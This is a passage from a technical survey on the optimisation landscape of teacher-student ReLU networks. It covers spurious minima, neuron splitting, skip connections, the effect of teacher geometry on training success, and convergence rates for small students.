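The teacher with three neurons at 120 degrees suggests how such a small network can have bad minima. A student of equal width that copies the reversed teacher has zero loss and a positive definite Hessian. Changing the teacher's angles slightly leaves a strict local minimum near the reversed copy, but its loss is generally positive because the teacher neurons no longer sum to zero.

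Zimmermann and colleagues use the splitting argument in reverse to show that a bad minimum remains at every width. At their equal-width minimum, one student neuron has a positive S_i in the direction perpendicular to itself. Splitting this neuron into any number of parallel copies therefore leaves a local minimum, because tilting the copies apart raises the loss. This is consistent with the theorem of Safran and colleagues, which assumes an orthonormal teacher and shows only that some neuron can be split to give a saddle.

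Adding a trainable linear term β·x to the student, called a linear skip connection, removes these minima. If the teacher's output weights are positive, its neurons lie in a common plane and m ≥ k, then every local minimum with nonnegative student output weights provably has zero loss, however large the input dimension.

As in the work of Zhou and colleagues, the linear term accounts for the difference between a neuron and its reverse, which leaves an absolute-value problem where each neuron corresponds to a line through the origin instead of a direction. The proof shows that at any local minimum with nonnegative output weights, the active students lie in the plane of the teacher neurons. If the loss is positive, the student and teacher lines must alternate around the circle. This requires equal numbers of student and teacher lines, which is impossible when all student lines are distinct and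 m > k. The proof also rules out coinciding student lines at such a minimum. For m = k, it constructs a direction of negative curvature.

Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the result holds without the common plane. This would cover the orthonormal teachers with six or more neurons that Safran and Shamir studied. The first step of the proof works in any dimension, but the second depends on the order of lines around a circle. The theorem also does not establish that training converges, or how fast, because saddles remain and the absence of bad minima is not enough by itself.

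They prove a weaker result for finite samples. If the inputs represent the Gaussian distribution accurately enough, any student whose empirical loss is the lowest within a ball of fixed radius around it has zero empirical loss. The accuracy required depends on the radius, and the result does not rule out bad local minima that are lowest only within a smaller ball.

### Teacher angles and output signs

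Even with two neurons, the loss can have bad minima when the teacher's output weights have opposite signs. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* studies a student with two ReLU neurons learning a teacher with two ReLU neurons, both without biases. It assumes infinite Gaussian data and keeps the student's output weights optimal at every moment, so the loss depends only on the directions of the student neurons.

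The paper finds no bad minima at any angle between the teacher neurons when the teacher's output weights have the same sign. With opposite signs, there are bad minima where both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched. In this idealised setting, fewer initialisations lead to these minima as the angle between the teacher neurons grows.

The paper reports that in ordinary training on finite data with opposite signs, a larger share of runs fails as the angle grows. This is the reverse of the idealised trend, yet the paper describes the two patterns as similar, so the effect of the angle remains unclear. With equal signs, many runs now fail too, and the success rate is slightly lower than with opposite signs.

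The paper attributes these extra failures to neurons that leave the range of the data. A neuron with a trainable bias can move its switching hyperplane beyond all the samples. It then outputs zero or a linear function on the whole data set, and may never recover. Gaussian data with infinitely many samples is unbounded, so the idealised landscape has no minima of this kind.

Further simulations used larger teachers, with 2 to 16 neurons and 2 to 16 inputs. In almost every setting, students did best when the teacher neurons pointed in widely different directions and had output weights of both signs. They did worst when the neurons lay in a narrow cone and all had positive output weights. Changing only the directions or only the signs of the hardest teachers helped little. The poor solutions mostly had neurons outside the data range when the signs were equal, and were mostly bad minima within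 that range when the signs were mixed.

Training the output weights faster and the biases more slowly raised success rates by keeping more neurons in range. Replacing gradient flow with the Adam optimiser did not raise them. The chance of success thus depends on both the teacher and the training method. Because these networks have biases and trainable output weights, the percentages do not apply to the plain ReLU sum.

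### Two neurons, from random start to exponential convergence

The theory is most complete for two ReLU student neurons and two unit-norm teacher neurons at an angle of at most 90 degrees. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* shows that every critical point at which both students are nonzero is either a global minimum or a saddle with a direction of strictly negative curvature. It also proves that gradient flow on the population loss converges to the teacher, up to the order of the neurons, from almost every initialization, whatever its scale.

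When training starts from small weights, the students turn towards the bisector and come close to one of these saddles. For an orthogonal teacher, each student has length 0.76 at the saddle, and the loss there is 0.089. The loss has curvature −0.60 along opposite movements of the students within the teacher's plane, and −0.30 along opposite movements perpendicular to it. Near the saddle, a separation between the students therefore grows like e^(0.60t) in the plane and e^(0.30t) perpendicular to it.

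The initial separation along the relevant direction is only about as large as one coordinate of a random vector, so the escape takes longer in higher dimensions. For suitable small initializations, which occur with constant probability, the paper proves that the escape time contains a term ½ log d, where d is the number of inputs and the scale of each initial weight is held fixed. Multiplying d by 100 therefore adds about 2.3 units of time. In simulations, the time after the escape hardly depended on d.

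The global theorem gives no convergence rate, but the Hessian is positive definite at the teacher's weights, so every trajectory that converges to the teacher eventually converges exponentially. Together, these results describe equal-width training from almost any start, but only for two neurons and the population loss. They cannot both extend to all teacher sizes, because spurious local minima appear for orthonormal teachers with six neurons.

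### The same extra direction helps and hurts

Extra neurons help training reach global minima but worsen the geometry there. The curvature formula for a split neuron explains both effects. With an orthonormal teacher, the error at a bad minimum makes some S_i negative in at least one direction, so tilting the two copies in opposite directions lowers the loss. At a global minimum, the error is zero, so every S_i vanishes and the same tilts have zero curvature. This rules out the PL condition and slows convergence.

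Which effect matters more depends on the accuracy needed. With 17 teacher neurons, an equal-width student succeeds in about 13% of runs, so one success should take about eight attempts on average. Once close to the teacher, a successful run reduces the loss from 10^-3 to 10^-6 in about 38 units of time, and to 10^-18 in about 190. When two student neurons share one teacher neuron, the same reductions take about 110 and 1.2 million units. If we ignore the early phase of training, extra neurons are competitive for reaching a loss of 10^-6, but repeated equal-width runs reach 10^-18 far faster.

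In the tested range, the equal-width success rate keeps falling as the teacher gets wider, so repeated attempts become less practical. One can instead train a student with extra neurons until it is close to the teacher, then replace the student neurons around each teacher neuron with a single neuron equal to their sum. If the result is close enough to the teacher, the equal-width theory applies and the remaining error decays exponentially.
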